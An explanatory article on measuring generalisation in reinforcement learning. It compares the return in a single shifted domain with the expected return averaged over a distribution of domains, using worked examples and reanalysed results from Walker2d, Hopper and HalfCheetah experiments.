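# Testing on one shifted domain or averaging over many: two measures of generalisation in reinforcement learning

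## What are the two measures, and where does the distinction come from?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Most training happens in simulators, which seldom exactly match the conditions the program meets afterwards. Generalisation is the ability to keep earning reward when conditions change. Researchers can measure it by testing the trained program in one chosen environment that differs from the training environment, or by averaging its results over many environments. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, called the score in one environment the "testing return" and the average over many the "expected testing return".

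Zhao and colleagues used five tasks, including Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They varied mass, friction, gravity and a constant horizontal wind, but mass and floor friction are enough to show how the measures work.

At each time step, the robot is in some state (its joint angles and velocities) and its controller picks an action (the forces its motors apply). The simulator then computes the next state and gives a reward, for example for forward progress. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes this loop mathematically. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward rule, a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less, and a probability distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

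A policy π maps what the robot observes to the actions it takes. A rollout is one episode run with that policy. Its trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions in the episode, and its return R(τ) is the sum of the rewards collected, possibly discounted. The training seed is the number that fixes the randomness in one training run, and two seeds give different policies even when everything else about the training is the same.

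A domain is one environment at one setting of its parameters: a robot of a certain mass on a floor of a certain friction. Θ stands for those numbers. The two measures are then

η_Θ(π) = E[R(τ)], with starting states and transitions taken from domain Θ

η_p(π) = E[η_Θ(π)], with Θ drawn from the distribution p

where E means the expected value, the average over everything random.

Suppose a policy has an expected return of 3,000 with the robot's normal body on the normal floor, 2,400 with a heavier body and 1,200 on a slippery floor. Each of these is a value of η_Θ. To calculate η_p, the tester also needs a test distribution, which gives each domain a probability. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected testing return is 1,500 + 720 + 240 = 2,460. Other probabilities would give a different result for the same three returns, so the meaning of η_p depends on what the probabilities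 represent.

Both η_Θ and η_p are averages. Even with mass and friction fixed, the robot starts each episode in a slightly different posture, its sensor readings contain errors, and its motors deliver slightly more or less force than the controller commanded. η_Θ averages over all of this variation, and a tester can only estimate it from a finite number of rollouts. Zhao and colleagues ran 20 rollouts per policy in each test condition and trained 12 policies per training setting, each from its own seed, so a typical figure of theirs is based on 240 rollouts. Neither definition includes the averaging over training seeds, because η_Θ(π) and η_p(π) are properties of one policy. The mean over seeds describes the training method.

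### Noise and domain variation

Zhao and colleagues' model has randomness at several timescales. Sensor readings, motor commands and the robot's motion receive fresh noise at every time step. The starting state is drawn once per episode, and the parameters in Θ, such as mass and friction, stay constant for the whole episode. Zhao and colleagues also count the strength of the noise among the parameters that define a domain, so a policy trained in a noise-free simulator and tested with noisy sensors has undergone a domain shift, even though the robot and the floor are unchanged.

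Two of their test settings change the same physical parameters at different rates. In "Env", the simulator drew new parameter values at every time step, while in "Dom" it drew them at the start of a trial and then held them fixed. If the robot's mass varies around its normal value hundreds of times in an episode, as in Env, the heavy and light moments largely cancel, and a gait that suits the normal mass has a fair chance of still working. In Dom, a robot that starts heavy stays heavy for the whole episode, so no light moments offset the extra mass.

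By the definitions, η_p is needed only when the parameters are held fixed. If they are redrawn at every time step, the redrawing is part of a single domain's transition probabilities, so η_Θ already averages over it. Zhao and colleagues do not apply this distinction strictly, and report results under both per-step noise and held parameters as "expected testing return".

The two kinds of variation also differ in what a policy could in principle do about them. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues pointed out in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011) that the uncertainty in a random transition is irreducible: once an agent knows the transition probabilities, more data won't help it predict the next outcome. Uncertainty about which environment the agent faces shrinks as data comes in. A walking controller with some memory could work out from its first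 few steps that its body is heavy and shorten its stride for the rest of the episode, but it could not anticipate the next random sensor error in this way.

### What counts as one domain

Mathematically, the single domain and the family of domains are the same kind of object. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe families of environments with the contextual Markov decision process. ("Zero-shot" means that the policy gets no further training in, or data from, the test environments.) They credit this formalism to Hallak and colleagues (2015) and use a later version by Ghosh and colleagues. The context c is whatever distinguishes one member of the family from another, so for the robot it is the pair of mass and friction, the same as Θ.

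The construction folds the context into the state. Each state of the larger process is a pair, made up of a context and an ordinary robot state s. An episode begins with a draw of c from p(c), followed by a draw of s from the starting states that belong to c. After that the robot moves as usual, and any transition to a pair with a different context has probability zero. The outcome meets every requirement of a decision process, with the draw of mass and friction now part of its starting distribution. Its expected return follows from averaging in two stages, first over what happens within a context and then over contexts:

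E[R(τ)] = E[ E[R(τ) given c] ] = E[η_c(π)] = η_p(π)

The expected testing return over a family of domains is therefore the plain testing return of one larger domain. Conversely, putting all the probability on a single context turns η_p back into η_Θ. If the robot cannot sense its own mass, the larger domain is partially observable: the policy sees part of the state and has to infer the rest. Whiteson and colleagues had already interpreted it this way in 2011, treating the environment as a hidden component of the starting state.

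What counts as "one domain" is a modelling choice. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a platform game that generates each level deterministically from one of 2^32 seeds. An agent's test score is its average over 10,000 episodes, each on a level sampled from the test set. This score is an expected testing return if each level counts as a domain, but a testing return if the whole game does, with the level as one more thing that varies at the start of an episode. A designer who changed the generator to build harder levels and tested a trained agent on them could fairly call this a test in one fixed, shifted domain, even though that domain would contain thousands of levels.

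Kirk and colleagues decide partly by convention what counts as a context. They count a level seed but not the random seed behind noisy dynamics, although in theory it could count too, because nobody can choose that kind of randomness outside a simulator. The convention seems sensible, but it means that a reader who sees a score "under domain shift" also needs to know what the simulator still randomises between episodes.

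### From generalised domains to contextual processes

Scoring over a distribution of environments is much older than the two names. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, were worried about Mountain Car, a benchmark in which a car must reach the top of a hill. Researchers had studied it so thoroughly that the optimal policy was common knowledge. An algorithm that played that policy from the first episode would beat every competitor without learning anything.

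Their remedy was the generalised domain, a set of decision problems together with a probability distribution over the set. For each run the evaluator samples one problem, and the score is the average over runs. They had developed the scheme for the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition, which they helped to organise, partly to discourage entries hard-coded for particular events. (In their notation Θ is the whole set of problems, where Zhao and colleagues use it for the parameters of one.)

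In their 2011 paper, Whiteson and colleagues called the underlying fault evaluation overfitting, meaning that an algorithm does well in the evaluation but not in the conditions the evaluation was supposed to represent. In supervised learning, where a program learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, the familiar form is overfitting to the data. They thought this was a minor problem in reinforcement learning, because a simulator supplies unlimited fresh data. But a designer can also use this data to tune an algorithm until it suits one environment and no other, which they called environment overfitting. They considered an algorithm fit if it was customised to the intended range of environments, and overfit only if it was customised to the test at the expense of that range.

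Whiteson and colleagues backed the argument with a small experiment on tile coding, a method that cuts the range of each state variable into tiles and learns a value for each tile. The ordinary version must be given the range in advance, while a range-adaptive version stretches its tiles as new values appear. The adaptive version cannot show an advantage on a single benchmark, because the designer can find the range beforehand and build it in. Whiteson and colleagues built randomised versions of Mountain Car and two other standard problems, with observations rescaled and distorted differently in each environment. They tuned each method on 25 sampled environments and tested it on 100 others. The adaptive version did significantly better than one with a fixed range wide enough for every environment, and roughly matched a "cheater" that was given the correct range each time. They conceded that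 they had designed the distribution to favour adaptation, but the experiment still establishes the narrower point that testing in any one environment can hide a useful property that shows up when the environment varies.

Whiteson and colleagues scored a learning algorithm that kept learning during the test run. In 2009 they expected that no fixed policy would do well across a generalised domain, except in degenerate cases. Zhao and colleagues use η_Θ and η_p to score a policy after training has stopped. This change came with deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a neural network that takes a long time to train. Deep reinforcement learning also made the 2009 expectation look too pessimistic, at least for some families of environments. Cobbe and colleagues reported that, given enough levels and training time, their algorithms learned a near-optimal policy for all CoinRun levels.

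Several groups began separating training from testing at about the same time. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) used separate sets of random seeds to generate the starting conditions for training and testing. They distinguished generalisation within a task, where the simulator stays the same, from generalisation out of the task, where its dynamics, rewards or starting distribution change. Cobbe and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, plus one agent on an unbounded supply, and tested them all on unseen levels from the same generator. They found substantial overfitting below 4,000 training levels and a noticeable amount even at 16,000.

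*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) has the setup closest to the walking robot. It uses six control tasks, each in three versions. The deterministic version keeps the default parameters, the random version draws new parameters at every reset from a range around the defaults, and the extreme version draws them from outside that range. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged walker, the default torso density is 1,000, the random version ranges from 750 to 1,250, and the extreme version uses 500 to 750 and 1,250 to 1,500. The paper also gives a formula for the expected reward over a distribution of environments, which is η_p in different notation. Zhao and colleagues then presented this average alongside the return in a single shifted domain, named both measures, and reported results for each in a benchmark.

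Later papers usually describe the problem as a contextual process. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) aims to maximise expected return over an evaluation distribution of contexts distinct from the training distribution. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) follows Kirk and colleagues in using separate sets of contexts for training, for tests inside the training range and for tests outside it. The older practice of training in a single default environment also continues. The experiments in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) train agents only at the default physical settings, tune the reward on environments with two parameters multiplied by factors between 0.1 and 3.0, and then test in unseen environments.

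### The generalisation gap

Many papers also report how much a policy's return drops between training and testing. Kirk and colleagues define the generalisation gap as the expected return over the training contexts minus the expected return over the test contexts. Zhang and colleagues used an empirical version, the mean return from the training seeds minus the mean return from 100 test seeds. This empirical gap can be positive without any domain shift. On Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, policies trained from a few starting states did worse from new ones, and the difference faded at around 10 training seeds.

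Once the domain can change, the gap depends on which measure supplies the test score. Take the invented policy again, trained on the normal robot and floor with a return of 3,000. Its gap is 600 when the tester chooses the heavier body, 1,800 when the tester chooses the slippery floor, and 540 under the test distribution given earlier. The last figure is the average of the gaps in the separate domains,

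η_train − η_p = E[η_train − η_Θ], with Θ drawn from p,

and it comes out smaller than either of the others because half the probability sits on the training domain, where the gap is zero. If the tester leaves that domain out and keeps the other two in the same proportion, the gap rises to 1,080. The policy has not changed in any of this.

The generalisation gap also depends on the training domains. Under domain randomisation, which draws a new domain for each training episode, the training return is an average over easy and hard domains. A test in one easy domain may then give a higher return than training did, which makes the gap negative.

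Packer and colleagues found that the same agents had a different gap for each test distribution. Agents trained on the deterministic version usually lost a good deal of performance on the random version and more on the extreme one. For PPO, a widely used training algorithm, the summary success rate was 78.22% for training and testing on the deterministic version and 70.57% for training and testing on the random version. These two figures come from different policies, so the difference between them does not measure a generalisation gap. The third summary figure, 48.37% for extrapolation, also combines results from different policies, because it is a geometric mean over three combinations of training and test versions.

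A small gap also doesn't guarantee a good policy. A robot that immediately falls over on every floor has a gap close to zero. The gap may also mean little if rewards are on different scales in training and testing. Kirk and colleagues recommend judging methods mainly by their test performance in specific settings and using the gap as a secondary measure, for example to separate algorithms with nearly equal test scores.

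## When do the two measures rank the same policies differently?

Suppose an engineer has trained two policies, A and B, for a robot that carries loads, and must choose one. The domains differ only in payload. The expected returns below are invented.

| Payload | Policy A | Policy B | A minus B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light | 950 | 700 | 250 |
| Default | 900 | 700 | 200 |
| Heavy | 200 | 600 | −400 |
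| Equal-weight average | 683 | 667 | 17 |

A test with the heavy payload alone puts B ahead by 400 points. An average with equal weights puts A ahead by 17, because A's combined lead with the light and default payloads is slightly larger than B's lead with the heavy one.

The equal weights are an assumption about the job. If heavy payloads have probability h and the other two share the rest equally, the expected testing returns are

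η_p(A) = 925(1 − h) + 200h = 925 − 725h

η_p(B) = 700(1 − h) + 600h = 700 − 100h

The two lines cross at h = 0.36. An engineer who expects 30% of loads to be heavy should pick A (708 for A, 670 for B). A colleague who expects 40% should pick B (635 for A, 660 for B), even though the two agree about every test result.

These figures are calculated as if the returns were known exactly. According to *AnyRank* (2026), robotics researchers usually summarise a policy by a single number, such as a mean, from 20 to 30 rollouts on hardware. With so few rollouts, a lead of 17 points may well be due to chance. But the reversals in this section would remain even with unlimited rollouts.

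### The weighted difference

The payload example follows from a general rule. The difference between two policies in expected testing return is the p-weighted average of their differences in the separate domains:

η_p(A) − η_p(B) = Σ p(Θ) [η_Θ(A) − η_Θ(B)]

An integral replaces the sum when Θ varies continuously. For the robot, the sum is 250 times the probability of a light payload, plus 200 times that of a default payload, minus 400 times that of a heavy one. A single-domain test puts all the weight on one of these differences, so any disagreement between the two measures about a pair of policies comes from different weights on the same differences.

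One policy is at least as good as another under every p exactly when it is at least as good in every domain. A policy that is worse in even one domain falls behind under a distribution concentrated there, while a policy that is at least as good in every domain cannot have a lower average. Such a policy is said to dominate the other, and the tester can compare the two without choosing a distribution. Neither policy dominates in the payload example, but they can sometimes be ranked without exact probabilities. A ranks higher when h is below 0.33, and B when h is above 0.385, however the remaining probability is split between light and default payloads.

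With only two policies, the one with the higher average must also have the higher return in at least one domain. With three, a policy can have the highest average without winning in any domain. Suppose policy C returns 850, 800 and 500. It is second with every payload, so no single-domain test would select it, yet its equal-weight average of 717 is the highest of the three. As h rises from zero, A is best up to 0.25, C from there to about 0.56, and B beyond that.

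A tester also sets weights, perhaps without meaning to, by choosing the test domains. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, warn that uniform weighting can introduce bias when a benchmark contains many slight variants of one domain. Adding a second heavy payload, almost identical to the first, to the robot's three tests raises h to 0.5. B then wins by 650 to about 563, although the tester has learned nothing new about either policy.

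The same rule applies to a third measure, which Zhao and colleagues used because a tester may not know how much the test conditions will vary. They calculated the expected testing return at a series of noise strengths or domain spreads, then estimated the area under the curve by multiplying each value by the step between settings and adding the results. Apart from a constant factor, this area is an average of the expected returns, so it is itself an expected testing return under one blended distribution. For domain shift, all the distributions in the blend have the same centre, so domains near the default count for more than they would under the widest distribution alone. The tester no longer has to guess a single spread, but the measure still depends on the tester's choice of a distribution p.

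### The average domain and the average return

It is tempting to replace the whole distribution with its centre: if the robot's mass varies around a normal value, test it at the normal value. This gives the right average only in special cases. Suppose a policy's return depends on the mass m, in multiples of the normal mass, as

η_m(π) = 1000 − 4000(m − 1)²

and that m has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. At the average mass the policy scores 1,000. Its expected testing return is lower, because a robot that is too heavy loses return and a robot that is too light does not win it back. The average of (m − 1)² is the variance, 0.04, so the expected testing return is 1000 − 4000 × 0.04 = 840. In a single shifted domain at m = 1.3, the same policy scores 640.

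A policy that returns 900 at every mass scores lower than the curved policy at m = 1, where the curved policy returns 1,000, but higher on the average and at m = 1.3. If its constant return were 700, it would score higher only at m = 1.3. The ranking on the average also depends on how widely the masses are spread. A constant return of 900 exceeds the curved policy's average once 4000 times the variance is more than 100, at a standard deviation of about 0.16, even if the average mass stays the same.

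This is an instance of Jensen's inequality: when a curve bends downwards, the average of its values is no higher than its value at the average. For a smooth curve and a small spread, the difference is roughly half the second derivative times the variance, and for a quadratic curve this is exact (here ½ × −8000 × 0.04 = −160). If return changed linearly with mass, the average return would equal the return in the average domain, and if the curve bent upwards, the average return would be higher. The average domain may also be one that no robot encounters. If half the robots have a mass of 0.8 and half 1.2, the mean is still 1 and the policy still averages 840, but no robot would score the 1,000 measured at m = 1.

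Zhao and colleagues' results for Walker2d show a loss of this kind in trained policies. They trained with PPO at the default settings, then tested in domains drawn from normal distributions centred on those settings. The mean return was 3,725 at a standard deviation of zero, 3,229 at 0.2 and 2,462 at 0.4. Doubling the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.4 multiplied the loss by about 2.5, from 496 to 1,263, whereas a quadratic curve would have multiplied it by four. One plausible reason is that return cannot keep dropping so steeply once the robot falls over in most episodes.

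### Rewards on different scales

An equal-weight average counts a point of return the same in every domain. Suppose the heavy-payload simulator gave twice the reward for the same behaviour. A's return there would be 400 and B's 1,200, and the averages would become 750 and 867. B would now have the higher average, although neither robot moves any differently. Doubling both returns would not change the order in the heavy-payload test alone.

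Reward scales differ between domains. Packer and colleagues give the example of a walking robot with a slightly heavier torso. The added weight changes how much energy the robot uses, which changes its reward in the simulator they chose. They add that two implementations of the same task may contain different reward functions that users cannot easily see.

The distortion can be large when an average covers many tasks. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) compared five learning agents on Atari games, with scores rescaled against baselines. One agent looked far better than the others on the mean, entirely because of its score in one game, Zaxxon. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, likewise warn that a few outlier tasks often dominate the mean. The median avoids this, but they object that it would stay the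 same even if scores on nearly half the tasks were zero. In the payload example, A's median is 900, and it would still be 900 if A dropped every heavy load.

#### Success rates

Packer and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring the percentage of episodes in which the policy reached a fixed goal, such as walking 20 metres, which stays the same when the torso is heavier. Suppose A delivers its load in 95%, 95% and 20% of episodes with the light, default and heavy payloads, and B in 90%, 90% and 85%. B then has the higher equal-weight average success rate, 88% to A's 70%, although A still has the higher average return. Much of A's return with the lighter loads might come from speed, which the success rate doesn't measure.

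Even within one domain, success rate and average return can rank two policies in opposite orders. In Packer and colleagues' version of Mountain Car, each step costs one point, an episode lasts at most 200 steps, and success means reaching the hilltop within 110. A policy that always arrives at step 111 has an average return of −111 and a success rate of zero. A policy that arrives at step 100 half the time and otherwise never arrives has an average return of −150 and a success rate of 50%. Which is better depends on whether the 110-step limit matters for the job or is just a convenient cutoff.

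Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, make a similar complaint about tests of robot arms, where the standard measure is success or failure. A policy that completes 90% of a task and a policy that never moves both have a success rate of zero. They reanalysed trials in which finished subtasks had also earned partial credit. On an apple-cutting task with real robots, the partial scores separated two policies after 29 trials of each, while success counts had not separated them after all 50. Partial credit keeps more information from each rollout, but someone has to decide how much each subtask is worth.

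#### Rescaled returns

The other common approach keeps the return but rescales it between two reference points in each domain:

score = (return − low) / (high − low)

*Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the low point from a random policy and the high point from an expert or from the best a policy can do on that task alone. Researchers typically use a random player and an average human for Atari games.

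On each domain, the difference between two policies' rescaled scores is their difference in return divided by (high − low), because the low point cancels. Averaging rescaled scores therefore ranks policies exactly as averaging raw returns would if each domain's weight were divided by (high − low). Normalising the returns thus has the same effect on the ranking as changing the test distribution. The next table applies several reference points to the same returns of A and B, always starting from equal weights.

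| Reference points in each domain | A | B | Resulting weight on the heavy payload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (raw return) | 683 | 667 | 0.33 |
| Worst and best of A and B | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Zero, and the best of A and B | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Zero, and a third policy's return of 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Zero, and B's own return | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

*TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do data analysis, rescales scores between those of the worst and best entrants. With only A and B entered, the winner of each domain gets 1 and the loser 0, so A leads by two domains to one, and how badly it fails with heavy loads no longer matters. Adding other policies can change the order of A and B even though their own returns stay the same. If a third policy enters that returns zero with every payload, the bottom of the scale drops to zero and B takes the lead. If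 a fourth then enters that returns 1,000 with every payload, A leads again.

Jordan and colleagues object to the related practice of dividing each algorithm's performance by another algorithm's and averaging the ratios. They cite Fleming and Wallace (1986), who showed that changing the denominator can change the order. This happens in the last two rows of the table, where A leads when the denominator is 1,000 throughout, but B leads narrowly when the denominator is B's own return. A geometric mean (here the cube root of the product of the three returns) gives the same order whatever the denominator, and puts B ahead by 665 to 555. However, it is not an expected return, and it needs positive numbers.

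Dividing by the best achievable return gives a clearer measure than dividing by the other entrants' scores, because 0.8 then means 80% of what is possible in that domain. If 600 is the best any policy can do with a heavy load, the third row of the table is the right one to use, and B wins. If a better policy could reach 1,000, B's 600 scores only 0.6, and A wins. But the tester rarely knows the true maximum. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) notes that a high reference point can be harder to set than a low one, for which random guessing is often enough. A tester can train a specialist policy in each domain and use its return, but a poorly trained specialist sets the high point too low and gives that domain too much weight. Subtracting the best return instead of dividing by it gives the regret, which ranks policies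 in the same order as their average raw return.

If the reward measures something that adds up across domains, such as money earned or parcels delivered, a domain with larger returns should count for more, so the raw average is the right one to use. Rescaling makes sense when the differences in scale are an accident of how someone wrote the reward function. A dominant policy stays ahead under any of these linear rescalings, since dividing by a positive number never changes which policy is better in a domain. However, *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* also cuts its scores off at 0 and at the expert's level, so on its measure a dominant policy could tie with a policy it beats if both exceed the expert in every domain.

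## What have experiments found when policies were tested both ways?

The reversals in the payload example come from invented returns. To find out whether trained policies behave the same way, an experimenter has to score the same policies both in particular shifted domains and on average over a distribution. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) came close in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, where they published the returns of simulated robots in each of eight shifted domains and the average over all eight. Zhao and colleagues also calculated both measures, but mainly used their test scores to criticise judging algorithms by training return. Packer and colleagues published success rates that rank training methods, but the rates in different columns come from different policies.

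All three groups trained several policies per method, and the results varied a lot between policies. As a rough test, a difference between two methods should exceed the spread, meaning the larger of their two reported standard deviations. This test is rather strict because the mean of ten policies varies less than a single policy does, so a difference smaller than the spread may still be real.

### Eight single domains and their average

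Vinitsky and colleagues used three robots: HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. For each method, they trained ten policies with PPO from different seeds. The simplest method was to train only in the default domain. Another method, domain randomisation, drew a new torso mass and a new friction level for every rollout.

Their method trains the robot against adversaries. An adversary is a second neural network that adds its own commands to the robot's, at up to a quarter of the robot's maximum strength. Its reward is the robot's reward with the sign reversed. When there are three or five adversaries, the program picks one at random for each rollout, so the robot can't succeed just by learning to counteract a single adversary.

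Vinitsky and colleagues tested every policy on a grid of mass and friction values spanning the range used for domain randomisation (0.7 to 1.3 times the default for Hopper). They used the average over this grid to choose their training settings. For the final test they built eight held-out domains. In each Hopper domain, some parts (the torso, thigh, leg, foot or floor) had 1.3 times the default friction and the rest had 0.7 times. The result in one of these domains, averaged over the ten policies, is a testing return. The mean over all eight is an expected testing return in which each domain has probability 1/8.

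The results for Hopper under two of the methods were:

| Held-out domain | Domain randomisation | Three adversaries | Lead of three adversaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1,610 ± 310 | 2,210 ± 630 | 600 |
| B | 1,610 ± 290 | 2,240 ± 730 | 630 |
| C | 1,660 ± 260 | 610 ± 250 | −1,050 |
| D | 1,612 ± 360 | 2,220 ± 680 | 608 |
| E | 1,680 ± 280 | 600 ± 240 | −1,080 |
| F | 1,650 ± 360 | 2,080 ± 750 | 430 |
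| G | 1,560 ± 340 | 2,210 ± 680 | 650 |
| H | 1,710 ± 370 | 600 ± 230 | −1,110 |
| Average | 1,636 | 1,598 | −38 |

The averages are nearly equal, but testing on any one of these domains would have shown a large difference. Domain randomisation leads by more than 1,000 points in C, E and H, well beyond the spread. Training with three adversaries leads in the other five domains. All five of those leads are smaller than the spread, four of them by 100 points or less. If the standard deviations describe variation over the ten seeds, each of those four leads is about two and a half times its standard error, so they are probably not due to chance.

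Domain randomisation came first on the average but second on five of the eight single domains. However, its average lead of 38 points is too small to establish a ranking. There is stronger evidence that the choice of a single domain could determine which method came first.

The near-tie also depends on which eight domains Vinitsky and colleagues built. The policies trained against three adversaries average 2,192 in the five domains that suit them and 603 in the other three, C, E and H. Domain randomisation averages 1,608 in the first group and 1,683 in the second. The two methods' overall averages are equal when C, E and H have a combined weight of about 0.35, and weighting all eight domains equally gives them 0.375. If only two of the eight domains had been like C, E and H, the policies trained against three adversaries would have led by about 1,795 to 1,627. With four, domain randomisation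 would have led by about 1,646 to 1,398.

It would have been hard to predict in which domains the adversary-trained policies would do well. The floor has low friction in C, E and H, but also in A, where these policies did well.

Domain randomisation led clearly on the grid, by 2,662 to 2,039. It had trained on that range of masses and frictions, so the grid did not test it under a shift in distribution, and its lead there does not show that it would also lead on shifted domains.

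Two averages can also rank the same policies differently. Hopper policies trained in the default domain scored slightly higher on the grid than policies trained against a single adversary (1,182 to 1,094), but much lower on the held-out average (472 to 913). The single-adversary policies led by 720 to 780 points in five of the eight held-out domains, more than the spread in each case. In the other three, C, E and H, they trailed by 50 to 70 points, well within the spread.

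#### Where the measures agree

The tests conflicted much less on the other two robots. On Ant, domain randomisation had the highest mean return in every held-out domain and on both averages, and its lead over the next method exceeded the spread in four of the eight domains. On HalfCheetah, it came last in all eight domains and on both averages. For each robot, any of these tests would have led to the same verdict on domain randomisation relative to the other methods, although the smaller differences are uncertain.

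In one small reversal in HalfCheetah, training against one adversary beat default training on the held-out average, by 5,664 to 5,592, although default training had the higher mean in five of the eight domains. The single-adversary policies had the higher average because they led by 710 points in one domain, more than all the other differences put together. The standard deviation of the default-trained policies in that domain was 2,160, so this reversal may well be noise.

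### Training on a distribution and scoring badly on it

The домain-randomised policies' poor result on HalfCheetah is surprising, because they had trained on the same range of masses and frictions that the grid covers. They averaged 3,864 on the grid, against 5,659 for policies trained only in the default domain. Vinitsky and colleagues plotted the grid as a heatmap, with one cell for each combination of mass and friction. The domain-randomised policies did much better at low friction, and the researchers concluded that training had favoured those domains even though this lowered the average. A tester who picked a low-friction cell would therefore have got a better result than one who averaged the grid. The heatmap gives only means over ten seeds, so readers cannot check this reversal against the spread in a single cell.

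A trade-off between domains can't fully explain this result, because domain randomisation tries to maximise the average over its training distribution, and the default-trained policies had a higher average on the same range. Better policies for that objective existed, but training failed to find them. Vinitsky and colleagues also suspected that optimisation was part of the problem. When they moved the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5 and trained again, domain randomisation gave the most robust policies. The first result is therefore better evidence about training on that range than about domain randomisation in general.

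Vinitsky and colleagues found a sharper contrast when they swapped adversaries between training runs. A policy trained against a single adversary earned a high return against that adversary, but did far worse against an adversary from a run with any other seed. If the adversary counts as part of the environment, each adversary defines a domain, and the policy scored high only in its training domain. Policies trained against three adversaries kept their returns against three from another run. The researchers acknowledged that this could have been because the adversaries in the larger populations were weaker, but thought the better results in the held-out domains made this less likely.

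### Walker2d under a widening distribution

Zhao and colleagues also produced heatmaps of single shifted domains. Each cell shows the return of standard Walker2d policies, averaged over 12 seeds, at one combination of parameters such as body mass and wind. Returns fell quickly as the parameters moved away from their training values, and faster with mass than with wind. Beside the heatmaps, they plotted the average return over domains drawn from increasingly wide Gaussian distributions of all four of the robot's parameters. They did not check whether any cell ranks the algorithms differently from the average.

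Their Walker2d figures allow a comparison between the default domain and two averages. One group of policies trained in the default domain, and the other trained with domain randomisation (which they call multi-domain learning) at a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Standard deviation of test domains | Default training | Domain randomisation | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (default domain only) | 3,725.1 ± 343.7 | 3,417.9 ± 549.2 | −307.2 |
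| 0.2 | 3,228.7 ± 408.6 | 2,985.2 ± 486.4 | −243.5 |
| 0.4 | 2,462.3 ± 394.4 | 2,468.2 ± 341.9 | 5.9 |

Default training leads in the default domain, and domain randomisation catches up as the test domains become more varied. We would expect this pattern if varied training sacrificed some return in the default domain for robustness elsewhere, but none of the three differences exceeds the spread in the results. In the last row, domain randomisation leads by six points, with standard deviations of over 340. Zhao and colleagues reported no clear benefit from domain randomisation here. In the middle row, as with HalfCheetah in the grid test, the policies trained on the test distribution have the lower mean on it, though this time the gap could easily be chance.

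#### The area-under-curve score

In symbols, Zhao and colleagues' area under the curve is

AUC(π) = Δσ × [η_σ₁(π) + η_σ₂(π) + … + η_σN(π)]

Here η_σ is the expected return at strength σ of noise or domain shift, N is the number of strengths tested, and Δσ is the step between them. The area is N × Δσ times the mean of the N returns, so it depends on the range of strengths tested.

For default training, the area over the table's three rows is 0.2 × (3,725.1 + 3,228.7 + 2,462.3) = 1,883, and dividing by 3 × 0.2 gives a mean return of 3,139. For domain randomisation, the area is 1,774 and the mean return is 2,957. If a tester added a fourth spread at which the default-trained policies returned only 1,500, their area would rise to 2,183 even though their mean return would fall to 2,729. Areas are therefore comparable only when the test strengths are the same, and an area of 1,883 is not the robot's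 typical return.

Zhao and colleagues' published areas for Walker2d under domain shift put domain randomisation ahead, at 2,232.9 ± 601.8 against 2,114.3 ± 567.2 for default training. Default training has the larger total over these three rows, so the lead of domain randomisation must come from other spreads or from a different set of trained policies. That lead, 119 points, is much smaller than either ± value.

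The effect was much larger in HalfCheetah, where domain randomisation raised the area under domain shift from 1,871.0 ± 583.5 to 3,748.2 ± 1,550.7. The difference exceeds even the larger standard deviation, though the size of that deviation also indicates that some of the 12 policies gained much more than others. Domain randomisation raised the mean area under domain shift in all five tasks, and the rise exceeded the spread in two, HalfCheetah and the double pendulum (7,013.8 to 8,174.2).

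The same table probably contains a copying error. For per-step variation of the physical parameters, the HalfCheetah entries for domain randomisation and for training with noisy observations are identical to Hopper's, including the standard deviations. The entries for domain shift differ between the tasks, so the error, if it is one, doesn't affect the comparison above.

Both Vinitsky and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues trained simulated HalfCheetah robots with PPO, but domain randomisation hurt the average in one study and doubled the area score in the other. The studies varied different parameters over different ranges. Vinitsky and colleagues' second experiment, with the higher friction range, suggests that this difference alone could change the result.

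### Training return against test return

Zhao and colleagues mainly compare training return with the test area. They wanted to know whether the algorithm with the highest training return also generalises best. They report their two test measures side by side but never compare them with each other.

In Walker2d, policies trained without motor noise had a higher mean training return than policies trained with noise of strength 0.2 (3,128.6 against 2,694.8), but they scored lower when tested with noise. At strength 0.2, the policies trained without noise scored 2,096.3 ± 570.4 and those trained with it scored 3,044.0 ± 525.6. At twice that strength, the scores were 919.7 ± 249.5 and 1,951.5 ± 486.9. Both test differences are larger than the spread in either group.

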